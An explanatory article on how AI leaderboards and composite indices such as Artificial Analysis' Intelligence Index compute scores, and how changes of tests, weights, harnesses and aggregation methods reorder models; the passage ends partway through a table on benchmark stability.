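# How reliable are AI benchmark leaderboards? Index composition, vendor incentives and cost-performance curves

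## What is an AI leaderboard and how is its score made?

An AI leaderboard is a published ranking of AI models, ordered by their scores on tests or by people's votes on their answers. Most of the ranked models are large language models, which take in text, and often images, and write text in response. They can also operate other software when connected to it. Most rankings are based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring a model's answers. A leaderboard may report a single benchmark, combine several into one number called a composite index, or rank models by human votes without fixed tasks.

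In every case, whoever runs the test chooses the parts of the procedure that produces the score. Following one task from start to finish shows where those choices are.

### From prompt to score

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark in which a model works at a computer's command line. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, each task is a folder containing a written instruction, a small sealed-off computer environment and a test script. The instruction becomes the model's prompt.

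A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness to list a directory or run a program. A harness is the software around a model in a test: its tools, memory, turn limits and prompts. It runs the commands the model writes, returns the output to the model, and stops the attempt at the turn limit. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and publishes rankings, runs the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 in a harness called mini-swe-agent, which gives the model a command shell, shows it the whole transcript at every step and allows at most 500 steps.

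The harness can change a model's score by several points. Terminal-Bench keeps its own leaderboard for version 2.1, an earlier set of 89 tasks. On that leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% with Codex CLI, a harness from the model's developer, OpenAI, and 78.2% with Terminus 2, the benchmark team's harness. Each row therefore lists both a harness and a model.

The tester also has to pick an effort level, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has five (low, medium, high, xhigh and max), according to Artificial Analysis' page on the model, *Claude Opus 5*. Leaderboards therefore carry names like "Claude Opus 5.5 (max)", and one model can fill several rows with very different scores. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5.0 of its composite, the Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at max.

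Once the model signals that it has finished, a grader scores its work. Terminal-Bench's grader is a program that runs the task's tests in an environment the model never touched. The task passes only if every test passes, so a model that passes nineteen of twenty tests scores zero on that task.

A program can easily check whether code runs, but not whether a memo answers the question, so testers grade work like memos with an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. For example, Surge AI's benchmark GDP.pdf contains questions about long professional documents, and Artificial Analysis uses the model GPT-5.6 Luna to check each answer against a list of criteria. Each call to the judge includes the task, the answer and one criterion, but not the source document or the name of the model that wrote the answer. Without the source document, the judge can catch only errors that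 the criteria cover.

Models rarely do exactly the same thing twice, so testers often repeat each task. Artificial Analysis attempts every Terminal-Bench 4.0 task three times, which makes 198 attempts, and reports pass@1, the share of first attempts that succeed. Each repeat starts afresh, so every attempt counts as a first one, and the formula is a plain average:

pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

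where p is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and k is the number of attempts. The top score in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* is 67.2%, for Kimi K3.1 Pro. That works out at 133 successes in 198 attempts. Gemini 4 Carbon (high), in second place with 65.2%, had 129.

Averaging is itself a choice, and a different one can crown a different model. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark* covers 80 data-analysis tasks with five attempts each, and gives the results in three ways:

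| Measure | What counts | Leader | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pass@1 | share of single attempts that succeed | Inkling 2 Small | 71.3% |
| pass@5 | tasks solved at least once in five attempts | Inkling 2 Mini | 91.3% |
| pass^5 | tasks solved on all five attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 62.5% |

Pass@5 is relevant to someone who can easily check an answer and try again, while pass^5 matters more to someone who wants to leave the model unattended.

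### Ranking by human votes

Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena) ranks models by people's preferences, so it can cover requests that have no right answer to test against. A visitor types any prompt and receives two answers, labelled A and B, from models that the site has picked. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, a 2026 paper, lists four voting options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote cast with the names showing does not count towards the ranking.

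Arena then turns the votes into Elo ratings. An Elo rating is a strength number fitted to the results of pairwise comparisons, and chess players have used such ratings for decades. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, the post that launched the site, adopted the chess system for a first table of nine models and 4,700 votes. If A and B stand for the two ratings, the probability that model A wins is

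P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

If A has 1,500 points and B has 1,400, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to that power is about 0.56, and 1/(1 + 0.56) is about 0.64, so voters should prefer A roughly 64 times in 100. Equal ratings give 50%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%. Only the difference between the ratings enters the formula, so if Arena added 1,000 points to every model, the predictions would stay the same.

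Arena has since changed how it fits the ratings. The chess system updates a rating after each game and gives recent games more weight, because players get better or worse over the years. A fixed version of a language model does not change, so LMSYS, the research group that ran the site at the time, switched to the Bradley-Terry model. It explained the switch in a later post, also titled *Chatbot Arena* (2023). Bradley-Terry uses the same curve, but the ratings are fitted to all the votes at once, regardless of order, to make those votes as probable as possible. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

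The fullest account of the method is a paper by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), again under the title *Chatbot Arena*, which reports about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024. It writes the curve with the number e in place of 10:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Multiplying these coefficients by 400/ln 10, about 174, converts them to the familiar chess scale. People still call the result Elo.

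### A composite index, worked through

Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index is a weighted average of benchmark scores. Version 5.0.1, from November 2026, has nine evaluations in four categories, and each category carries 25% of the total. (The company's site already lists a version 5.0.2, and earlier versions used other tests and weights.)

| Category | Evaluation | What the model has to do | Tasks × attempts | Grader | Weight |
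| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge Work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | produce files for long business projects | 91 × 1 | LLM judges | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | carry out office workflows across simulated apps | 657 × 1 | program | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | answer questions on long professional documents | 100 × 5 | LLM judge | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | change the code of real open-source projects | 132 × 3 | program and LLM judge | 15% |
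| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | complete technical tasks at the command line | 66 × 3 | program | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | carry out research workflows at the command line | 70 × 3 | program | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | solve research-level physics problems | 40 × 5 | benchmark's own grading server | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | answer factual questions, or decline to | 3,000 × 1 | LLM judge | 15% |
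| | HLE-Diamond | answer expert-level academic questions | 1,000 × 1 | LLM judge | 10% |

AA-Omniscience contributes two scores to the index, accuracy (10%) and a non-hallucination rate (5%), which falls when a model makes up answers. Evaluations that use an LLM judge for at least part of the grading make up 60% of the index (the sum of their weights in the last column). The weights depend little on the number of questions. AA-Briefcase's 91 tasks count as much as AA-Omniscience's 3,000 factual questions, so one task counts about as much as 33 questions.

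With every score on a scale from 0 to 100, the formula is

Index = sum of (weight × score)

Claude Opus 5.5 (max) led version 5.0, which had the same weights, with a score of 58. It scored 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science and 61% on the CritPt subset, so it earned 0.15 × 59 + 0.10 × 61, or about 15 of the 25 points available in the Science category. It earned another 0.15 × 46 = 6.9 points from FrontierCode and 0.10 × 68 = 6.8 from HLE-Diamond. The remaining points, about 29, came from the other five evaluations. Version 5.0.1 calculated the score the same way but regraded the physics problems.

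AA-Briefcase needs an extra step, because its result is an Elo rating and not a percentage. Models work as agents on simulated business projects and hand in spreadsheets, presentations and memos. LLM judges from a panel of three check each submission against pass/fail criteria, and they also compare pairs of submissions for the quality of the analysis and of the presentation. Artificial Analysis combines all of this into one rating per model, on a scale that sets GPT-5.5 (medium) at 1,000. It fits the ratings with a variant of Bradley-Terry that allows for unreliable judges, so the win formula above holds only roughly here. The rating then becomes a score:

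score = clamp((Elo − 500) / 2000)

"Clamp" means that values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1, so a rating of 500 or less scores 0 and a rating of 2,500 or more scores 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which led this evaluation when version 5.0 launched, had a rating of 1,812. That converts to 0.656, or 65.6 on a scale of 0 to 100, and adds 9.8 points to the index after weighting.

An extra 100 Elo points on AA-Briefcase raise a model's score on that benchmark by 100/2000 = 0.05, or 5 points out of 100. Because AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%, this raises the index by 0.75 points. In version 5.0, Claude Opus 5.5 (max) led GPT-6 Astra (max) by one point. A model could make up one point by gaining 133 Elo points on AA-Briefcase, 6.7 percentage points on FrontierCode, or 20 percentage points on GDP.pdf.

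The index value alone does not show which of these happened. Composites can also be built without a weighted average. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for example, uses a statistical model to estimate a single ability value for each AI model.

### Who uses the rankings

Policy analysts use Arena ratings to compare countries. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), uses them to measure the gap between American and Chinese models. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464. The report concludes from these figures and the previous year's that the gap has effectively closed. It puts the gap at 2.7%, but that percentage means little because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary. The win formula is a better guide, and it predicts that with a 39-point lead, voters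 prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The report also uses Arena ratings to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones.

Developers use rankings in product launches. Artificial Analysis helped Anthropic evaluate Claude Opus 5 before its release on July 24, 2026. *Opus 5* (2026), an article Artificial Analysis published that day, ranked the model first by a narrow margin on the version of the index then in use.

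The company's home page, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, is aimed at buyers. It offers to help them choose a model and a provider, and links to a tool that recommends models by intelligence, speed and cost. It is harder to say how many purchases result, or how much leaderboards influence investors. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, wrote in April 2025 that billions of dollars of investment were being evaluated on Arena scores, but he offered this as a commentator's observation, not a documented case (Willison, 2025).

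The best argument for leaderboards is that an outside tester can test every model under the same conditions. Without them, a buyer would have to compare the figures that developers publish about their own models, and each developer chooses its own prompts, harnesses and effort levels. Stanford HAI finds that nonstandard prompting makes comparisons between models unreliable, and points to cases in which models did worse in independent tests than their developers had reported.

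On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 83.1% when each model runs in its own developer's harness. When both run in the shared harness, Terminus 2, Claude Fable 5 leads by 80.4% to 78.2%. The stated margins of error, about two points either way, are too wide to establish which model is better, but only the shared harness gives both models the same tools.

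Testing models under the same conditions has limits. Artificial Analysis states as a principle that it tests all models under identical conditions, but 272 of the 1,000 HLE-Diamond questions include an image. A model that cannot take images receives only the text of those questions but is still graded on all 1,000. This is arguably fair, since a buyer would run into the same limitation. Scores are also comparable only within one tester's results. Surge AI and Artificial Analysis both run the GDP.pdf tasks, but they feed in the documents differently and use different judges, and Artificial Analysis warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

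## How far can a ranking move when only the tests change?

In September 2026, three AI models changed places on the Intelligence Index within a week, although the models stayed the same. Artificial Analysis had replaced some of the index's tests.

### GPT-6 Astra's first week

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of the month. Artificial Analysis' results page *GPT-6 Astra (max)* first listed the model at 61 on version 4.1.1 of the index. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also scored 61, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was 5 points ahead of both.

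Many people had expected Astra to do better. The Korean journalist 서 (2026), in *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?* ("OpenAI's latest AI, Astra, in fifth place?"), reported that its 61 points made it joint fifth among 202 models. Meanwhile, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a generational leap. Neither is neutral, since OpenAI sells the model and Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI. South Korea's government had used the index to help evaluate candidates in its national AI model programme, and the dispute added to calls to rethink the next round.

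On September 4, Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.2 of its index. It announced that Claude Fable 5.1 still led, but that Astra was now second, 4 points ahead of Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 4.3 followed within days, and the company reported that Astra and Fable 5.1 were tied for first at 53, with Sol at 47.

| Version | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra compared with Claude Fable 5.1 |
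| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.1.1 (September 3) | level | 5 points behind |
| 4.2 (September 4) | 4 points ahead | behind, in second place |
| 4.3 (by September 9) | 6 points ahead | level |

Astra's score fell from 61 to 53 because the new tests were harder for every model, but its rank improved. Scores from different versions are therefore not comparable. In October the company launched a separate Progress Index for tracking models over time.

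Artificial Analysis also rewrote its launch article. The summary of September 3 said that Astra used fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than Sol for similar performance, "but this is outweighed by higher prices". The new text, which Artificial Analysis (2026) dated September 9, opens with the tie with Claude Fable 5.1 "at lower cost" and omits the 61. The two statements about cost are consistent because they compare Astra with different models. At max effort, Astra still cost about 60% more per task than Sol but less than half as much as Fable 5.1, which had become the natural comparison.

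The argument was mostly about Astra, but Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash moved at least as noticeably. It had scored 59 on September 2, 2 points below the score Astra received a day later. None of the top six models Artificial Analysis listed for version 4.3 came from Google, and the sixth scored 47, so Gemini 3.8 Flash now trailed Astra by at least 6 points.

### What went in and what came out

The version history at the end of Artificial Analysis's methodology page lists nine versions between January and November 2026, four of them in September.

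| Version | Start | Added or upgraded | Removed | Weights and grading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.0 | January | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | four categories at 25% each |
| 4.1 | June | GDPval-AA v2, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom, IFBench | Agents 34%, Coding 24%, Scientific Reasoning 24%, General 18% |
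| 4.1.1 | August | newer τ³-Banking data and grader | none | a new LLM judge for three tests |
| 4.2 | September 4 | AA-Briefcase (15%), GDP.pdf (10%) | GPQA Diamond | Agents 30%, General 30%, Coding 20%, Scientific Reasoning 20%; grading fixes for two tests |
| 4.3 | September | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%), AutomationBench-AA (5%) | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | same category weights; new image handling in GDP.pdf |
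| 4.3.1 and 4.3.2 | September | none | none | newer judges, then a new way of fitting Elo ratings |
| 5.0 | October 27 | FrontierCode 2.0 (15%), Terminal-Bench-Science (15%), HLE-Diamond (10%), CritPt v2 hard subset (10%), AA-Omniscience v1.1 (15%) | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, the first CritPt | four categories at 25% each; GDP.pdf cut from 10% to 5% |
| 5.0.1 | November | none | none | new grades for CritPt v2 |

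The tests are generally shifting from exam questions to longer tasks. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article about version 4.0, describes how the company dropped tests of general knowledge, competition mathematics and competition coding. The replacements included GDPval-AA, in which models produce documents, spreadsheets and diagrams.

Readers who look only at the columns of added and removed tests can miss changes in the weights. Version 4.2 removed only one test, GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. But it also cut the combined weight of the two older agent tests, GDPval-AA v2 and τ³-Banking, from 34% to 15%, a bigger change to the index than either addition.

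### The arithmetic of a swap

Suppose tests with a total weight of w leave the index, new tests with the same total weight take their place, and nothing else changes. A model's index score then changes by

d = w × (average score on the new tests − average score on the old tests)

with each average weighted in the same way as the index. Turned round, an index move of d points needs an average difference of d/w between the new tests and the old ones.

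Claude Fable 5.1 reportedly lost 4 points when Artificial Analysis replaced tests worth 15% of its index between versions 4.2 and 4.3. Its average on the new tests must therefore have been about 27 points (4/0.15) lower than on the old ones. The published scores are rounded to whole numbers, so the true loss could be anywhere from 3 to 5 points, and the difference between the old and new test averages anywhere from 20 to 33.

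The drop is large but believable. Fable 5.1 scored 52.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, scored 80.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in the Terminus 2 harness. If Fable 5.1 would have done about as well there, the switch to Terminal-Bench 4.0 alone took 0.10 × 28.4 = 2.8 points off its index score. The other swapped test and rounding could account for the rest. Harder tasks may not explain the whole 28-point gap, because Artificial Analysis also moved Terminal-Bench from Terminus 2 to the mini-swe-agent harness in the same update.

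The tests were also not quite the only thing that changed in version 4.3. GDP.pdf includes page images, some too large for a model's interface to accept, and Artificial Analysis began shrinking more of them to fit. The effect was probably small. Between the two announcements, Astra's score on GDP.pdf fell from 33.2% to 31% and Sol's from 28.2% to 27%. GDP.pdf has a weight of 10%, so these drops equal 0.2 and 0.1 index points. Fable 5.1 scored 26.2% before the fix. Even a drop to zero would have lowered its index score by only 2.6 points, so the image fix cannot explain a fall of 4.

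A fall that all models share leaves the order alone, so for a ranking it is more useful to apply the same sum to the lead of one model over another. The published scores allow a rough breakdown of Astra's lead over Sol, in index points:

| Source of Astra's lead over Sol | v4.1.1 | v4.2 | v4.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AA-Omniscience | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| AA-Briefcase | – | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| GDP.pdf | – | 0.5 | 0.4 |
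| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | – | – | 1.9 |
| AutomationBench-AA | – | – | 0.4 |
| All other tests (remainder) | −2.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Total | 0 | 4 | 6 |

Each figure is the difference between the two models' scores multiplied by the weight. For instance, Astra led by 19.2 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so the figure is 0.10 × 19.2 = 1.9. The breakdown assumes that the two models' AA-Omniscience scores and the formula that converts AA-Briefcase ratings stayed the same across the three versions. The remainder row includes the rounding error, so it could be off by about a point.

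Most of the AA-Omniscience row comes from the hallucination rate, which measures how often a model makes something up instead of declining when it doesn't answer a factual question correctly. Sol's rate was 92% and Astra's was 51%. This component has a weight of only 5%, but the 41-point difference gave Astra about 2 points of its 4-point lead in version 4.2.

The two new tests in version 4.2 contributed only about 1.1 points. More than half of the gain is in the remainder row, which covers the loss of GPQA Diamond, the smaller weights for the old agent tests, and the corrected grading. Astra went from about 2 points behind Sol to roughly level there, even though it trailed Sol by about 45 Elo points on GDPval-AA v2. In version 4.3, the gain came almost entirely from the new Terminal-Bench, on which Astra was far ahead of Sol.

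### Revising a test after a surprise

If testers look for faults only when a result seems wrong, they will find the errors that produce surprising results and miss the ones that produce expected results. The ranking will then drift towards what people already believed, even if each correction improves the test.

As a simplified case, suppose a new model is exactly as good as the old one, and any reasonable set of tests has an even chance of putting it ahead. If the tester switches to a second set whenever the first fails to put the new model ahead, the new model's chance of ending up ahead rises to 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. Both sets are fair, so the bias comes from the switching. Real test sets overlap heavily, so the bias would be smaller, but it would still favor the new model.

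Artificial Analysis explained the changes in the two announcements. It said it had been building parts of version 5 for months and had "deliberately held back updates" to keep the index stable while several major models came out. It also said that GPQA Diamond no longer separated the best models, and it felt that it could not wait for the full version 5 because progress had been so fast in the preceding weeks. In the announcement of version 4.3, it added that each change "stands on its own merits", and cited harder tasks, more private test sets and less saturation.

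The model page from September 3, which shows the score of 61, strongly supports the claim of earlier planning. It already listed AutomationBench-AA and had a separate chart of AA-Briefcase results for 94 models, so neither test was a hasty response to the criticism. But a company that already has scores on a candidate test can see which models would gain from adding it.

Planning the tests in advance also doesn't mean the release date was planned. The company says it chose parts of version 5 to bring forward, and it did so one day after a widely criticised result. Holding updates back during a run of launches is reasonable, but publishing them the day after the biggest launch undoes much of the benefit. Releasing the same tests a week earlier would have raised far fewer questions.

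Later results mostly support the revised order. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index also put Astra ahead of Sol. In version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index, which gives half its weight to new or heavily revised tests, Astra came second with 57 points. The third model had 55, so Claude Fable 5.1 must have been at least 2 points behind Astra. It had been 5 points ahead on version 4.1.1, so the gap shifted by at least 7 points in eight weeks. Version 5.0 comes from the same company, so it is not independent confirmation, but if the September tests had been picked only to help Astra, it probably would not have stayed so high after such a large change. Most likely, the September revisions improved the index, but the company made them in a way that left it unable to prove they were unbiased.

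One proposed remedy is to fix the revision dates in advance. In the simplified case above, replacing the tests on a set day, whatever the results, brings the new model's chance back to 50%. The drawback is that a saturated test would stay in the index until the next date, and in 2026 tests became outdated quickly. The tester could also still choose the tests and weights after seeing the scores, so those would need to be fixed too, at least a few weeks before any launch they might affect. An easier measure would be to publish old and new scores for every model side by side at each change, so that readers could separate the effect of the tests from the effect of the models.

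### Version 5 and the open-weights gap

Version 5.0 widened the gap between the best closed and open-weight models, which matters to governments as well as buyers. It was 3 points in version 4.3, and Artificial Analysis reported that it was 12 in version 5.0, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 46. But Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's weights. The best two models with available weights scored 32, which is 26 points behind Claude.

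Nearly all of the 12 points came from four tests that were new or heavily revised:

| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Weight | Share of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59% | 34% | 15% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 68% | 37% | 10% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 46% | 28% or less | 15% | at least 2.7 points |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 61% | 45% | 10% | 1.6 points |

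Together they account for at least 11 points, though they make up only half of the index. On the other half, which contains the tests that stayed and a cleaned-up AA-Omniscience, the two models scored within about a point of each other. Kimi K3.1 Pro even led all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

Some of the widening is only a change of scale, because harder tests spread scores out, even within single models. The gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5's lowest and highest effort levels grew from 20 points to 29, and GPT-6.1 Sol's doubled from 10 to 20. If the gap between open and closed models had grown by the same factors, it would have gone from 3 points to between 4 and 6. The rest of the widening must come from something about these particular tests.

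The wider gap has at least two possible explanations. The old tests may have been too easy to show a difference that was always there. Or the makers of open-weight models may have tuned them to older and better-known tests, which would fit with version 5.0's larger share of private test sets. The index scores are not enough to tell which is right, and a policymaker would draw different conclusions from each. In both cases, the gap grew by 9 points on October 27 because the tests changed, not because the models did. A chart that joins the two versions with a line would wrongly show the open-weight models suddenly falling behind.

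Even regrading old answers can move a score. Version 5.0.1 added no tests and only improved the grading of CritPt v2, using an update from the benchmark's authors. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), dated November 17, puts Claude Opus 5.5 at 59, one point higher than in October, and GPT-6 Astra at 57, unchanged. The regrading is the only change in the version history between those dates, so it probably caused the increase, which widened Opus 5.5's lead over Astra from one point to two.

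### One benchmark with two rankings

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, handles a similar problem by publishing two rankings instead of replacing one with another.

SemiAnalysis' benchmark *GDPx* has 206 tasks in 11 fields where the firm expects AI to earn the most money, including chip design, cybersecurity, finance and software engineering. The tasks are very hard, and in the early November results Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12.0%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (10.9%), GPT-6 Astra (9.6%), Meta's Muse Wonder Full (9.0%) and Claude Fable 5.1 (8.5%).

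Some models have safety classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests. These interfere with tasks in three of the fields, cybersecurity, biology and alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend). If a model refuses a task or its classifier blocks it, the task is scored as a failure, just like a wrong answer. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), the post that launched the benchmark, therefore includes a second ranking without those three fields.

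Muse Wonder Full has the clearest drop in the second ranking. It is fourth in the main ranking, only 0.6 points behind Astra. According to the post, without the three fields, OpenAI and Anthropic take most of the top places, Gemini 4 Carbon is the only other model close to Opus 5.5 and Astra, and Meta's models are well behind. The post also rates Muse Wonder Full as the best available model for cybersecurity by a clear margin, so the second ranking leaves out its strongest field.

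Leaving whole fields out removes the unfair failures of models that refuse, but it also discards other models' real successes. Someone choosing an AI system to find security holes would want those successes counted, and the refusals too, because a model that refuses the work is no use to them.

The second ranking, from late November, also used different scoring. In finance and law, a model normally gets credit only for a complete success, and in the first results almost every model scored zero in both. A field where every model scores zero lowers all the totals but doesn't affect the order. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, switched to partial credit for the second ranking so that those two fields could help separate the models. The November ranking therefore differs from the first in two ways, and either could explain why a model moved.

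OpenAI led both rankings. In the main one, its new GPT-6.2 Astra had 19.3%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. On the Intelligence Index that month, however, Fable 5.2 was first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Gemini 4 Carbon, fifth on GDPx with 10.9%, had overtaken Claude Opus 5.5 on the Intelligence Index.

Kan and colleagues argue that either of their rankings could be called correct, because refusals limit what a model is good for but are a poor measure of its intelligence. That seems right, and it is a good reason to publish both. The team makes a weaker argument in the launch post, where it is pleased at how well the second ranking fits its own impressions of the models. Other people complained that Astra's 61 did not fit theirs. Impressions from heavy use are evidence, and a ranking that contradicts all of them deserves a second look. But if testers keep adjusting a benchmark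 until it agrees with their impressions, they can no longer use it to find out where those impressions are wrong.

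## Is there a neutral way to combine many tests into one number?

Two people can run the same tests on the same models, get the same scores and still disagree about which model is better. Suppose that model A scores 90 on one test and 30 on another, while model B scores 80 and 38. Four common ways of combining the scores produce three different verdicts:

| Method | Model A | Model B | First place |
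| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 60 | 59 | A |
| Geometric mean (square root of the product) | 52.0 | 55.1 | B |
| Standardised scores | ahead by 0.5 on the first test | ahead by 2.0 on the second test | B |
| Number of tests won | 1 | 1 | tie |

The plain average depends on differences in points, so A's 10-point lead on the first test outweighs B's 8-point lead on the second. The geometric mean depends on ratios, so B's lead matters more, because B's 38 is 27% more than A's 30 while A's 90 is only 12.5% more than B's 80. Standardising divides each lead by the field's standard deviation on that test, which is roughly how far a typical model is from the average. The table assumes standard deviations of 20 points on the first test and 4 on the second. Counting wins ignores the size of the leads.

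All four methods are reasonable. They differ in how much weight they give a rise from 30 to 38 compared with a rise from 80 to 90, and the scores provide no basis for choosing one method over another.

The choice of method matters because models have different strengths. A model that led every test would come first under all four methods, but that is rare. In version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, six models each led at least one of the nine evaluations, and the overall leader, Claude Opus 5.5, led only three.

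### Weight times spread

In the plain average above, both tests have a weight of one half, but the first has far more influence. Models in this imaginary field typically differ by about 20 points on the first test and 4 on the second, so the first moves the average by about 10 points and the second by about 2. A test's influence is its weight times its spread. If every model scored 70 on a test, it would have no effect on the ranking, even at a weight of 90%.

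FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science each make up 15% of the Intelligence Index. In the version 5.0 results, the best open-weight model on FrontierCode was 18 points behind the leader, and the best one on Terminal-Bench-Science was 29 points behind. Although the two tests have equal weight, these gaps amount to 2.7 and 4.4 points on the index.

A test's influence on a composite can also change a lot while its assigned weight stays the same. As the top models approach the maximum score, their results bunch together and the test stops affecting their order.

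For tests that produce Elo ratings, the tester directly chooses how many Elo points cover the scale from 0 to 100. For AA-Briefcase, that number is 2,000, so the lead of about 90 Elo points that Artificial Analysis (2026) reported for GPT-6 Astra over GPT-5.6 Sol in September was worth 0.7 index points. If the company had chosen 1,000, the same lead would have been worth 1.35 index points, as if AA-Briefcase had twice the weight.

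Standardising, which gives every test the same spread, isn't neutral either. If models barely differ on a test, the small differences may be mostly chance, and standardising magnifies them. The result also depends on which other models are included. In the opening example, B wins because the spread on the second test is only 4 points. If adding some very weak models raised that spread above 16 points, A would move into first place, even though neither A's scores nor B's had changed.

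Small disagreements about weights do not always matter, even in a close race. Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by one point in version 5.0. It was 4 points ahead on FrontierCode and 4 points behind on Terminal-Bench-Science. Artificial Analysis would have to move 12.5 of FrontierCode's 15 percentage points of weight to Terminal-Bench-Science to erase the overall lead. A smaller shift would be enough between tests with wider gaps.

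### Counting ranks instead of points

An index can avoid comparing scales by using only the order of the models on each task. HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, ranks models by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. A one-point lead then counts as much as a thirty-point lead.

The trouble is that a model's winning rate depends on its opponents. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, give an example with nine tasks and three models, here called P, Q and R. A fourth model, S, then joins:

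| Tasks | Order with three models | Order after S joins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 tasks | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 tasks | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 tasks | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

Before S joins, P and Q share first place with 10 wins each, and R has 7. Afterwards Q has 19 wins, P has 16, S has 10 and R has 9. (The paper prints the equivalent of 17 for P, but its own rankings give 16.) Q beats S on all nine tasks, so nobody would pick S over Q. But P beats S on only six, so adding S breaks the tie in Q's favor, even though the order of P, Q and R stays the same on every task.

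A cleverer way of counting cannot fully solve this. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system based on rankings can meet a short list of modest conditions all at once. Zhang and Hardt apply the theorem to benchmarks by treating models as candidates and tasks as voters. With at least three tasks and three models, no method that uses only rankings can handle every possible pattern of results and also satisfy these conditions:

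- No single task decides the whole ranking.
- A model that beats another on every task ranks above it.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.

Winning rates meet the first two conditions but not the third. The difficulty arises because majorities can form a cycle. In the example, P beats Q on six of the nine tasks, Q beats R on seven, and R beats P on five, so any ranking must contradict at least one of these majorities.

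Arena's ratings can have the same problem. When every pair of models meets equally often, the Bradley-Terry method ranks them by total wins, so adding S would also move Q ahead of P. How much this matters depends on how circular the votes are. If voters' choices fit a single scale of quality, adding a weak model doesn't change the order, except by chance.

Arrow's theorem does not cover methods that use the scores themselves. A plain average of A's results stays at 60 no matter which other models take the tests. But someone then has to decide how points on different tests compare, a decision that ranking was meant to avoid.

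### Why varied tests make a ranking less stable

Zhang and Hardt also measured how easily the rankings of real benchmarks change. For seven benchmarks that average scores, they calculated what would happen if some of the correct answers in each task were swapped for random ones. This pulls all models towards the score they would get by guessing but should leave their order on the task alone. If a share α of the answers stays correct, a model's score on the task becomes

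new score = α × old score + (1 − α) × score from guessing

The last term is the same for every model, so the change has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying the task's weight by α. Zhang and Hardt were therefore, in effect, looking for the weights that would change each ranking the most.

They compared the result with the benchmark's diversity, which is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and 1 if the rankings are unrelated.

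| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models that swap places | Largest move by one model, as a share of the maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

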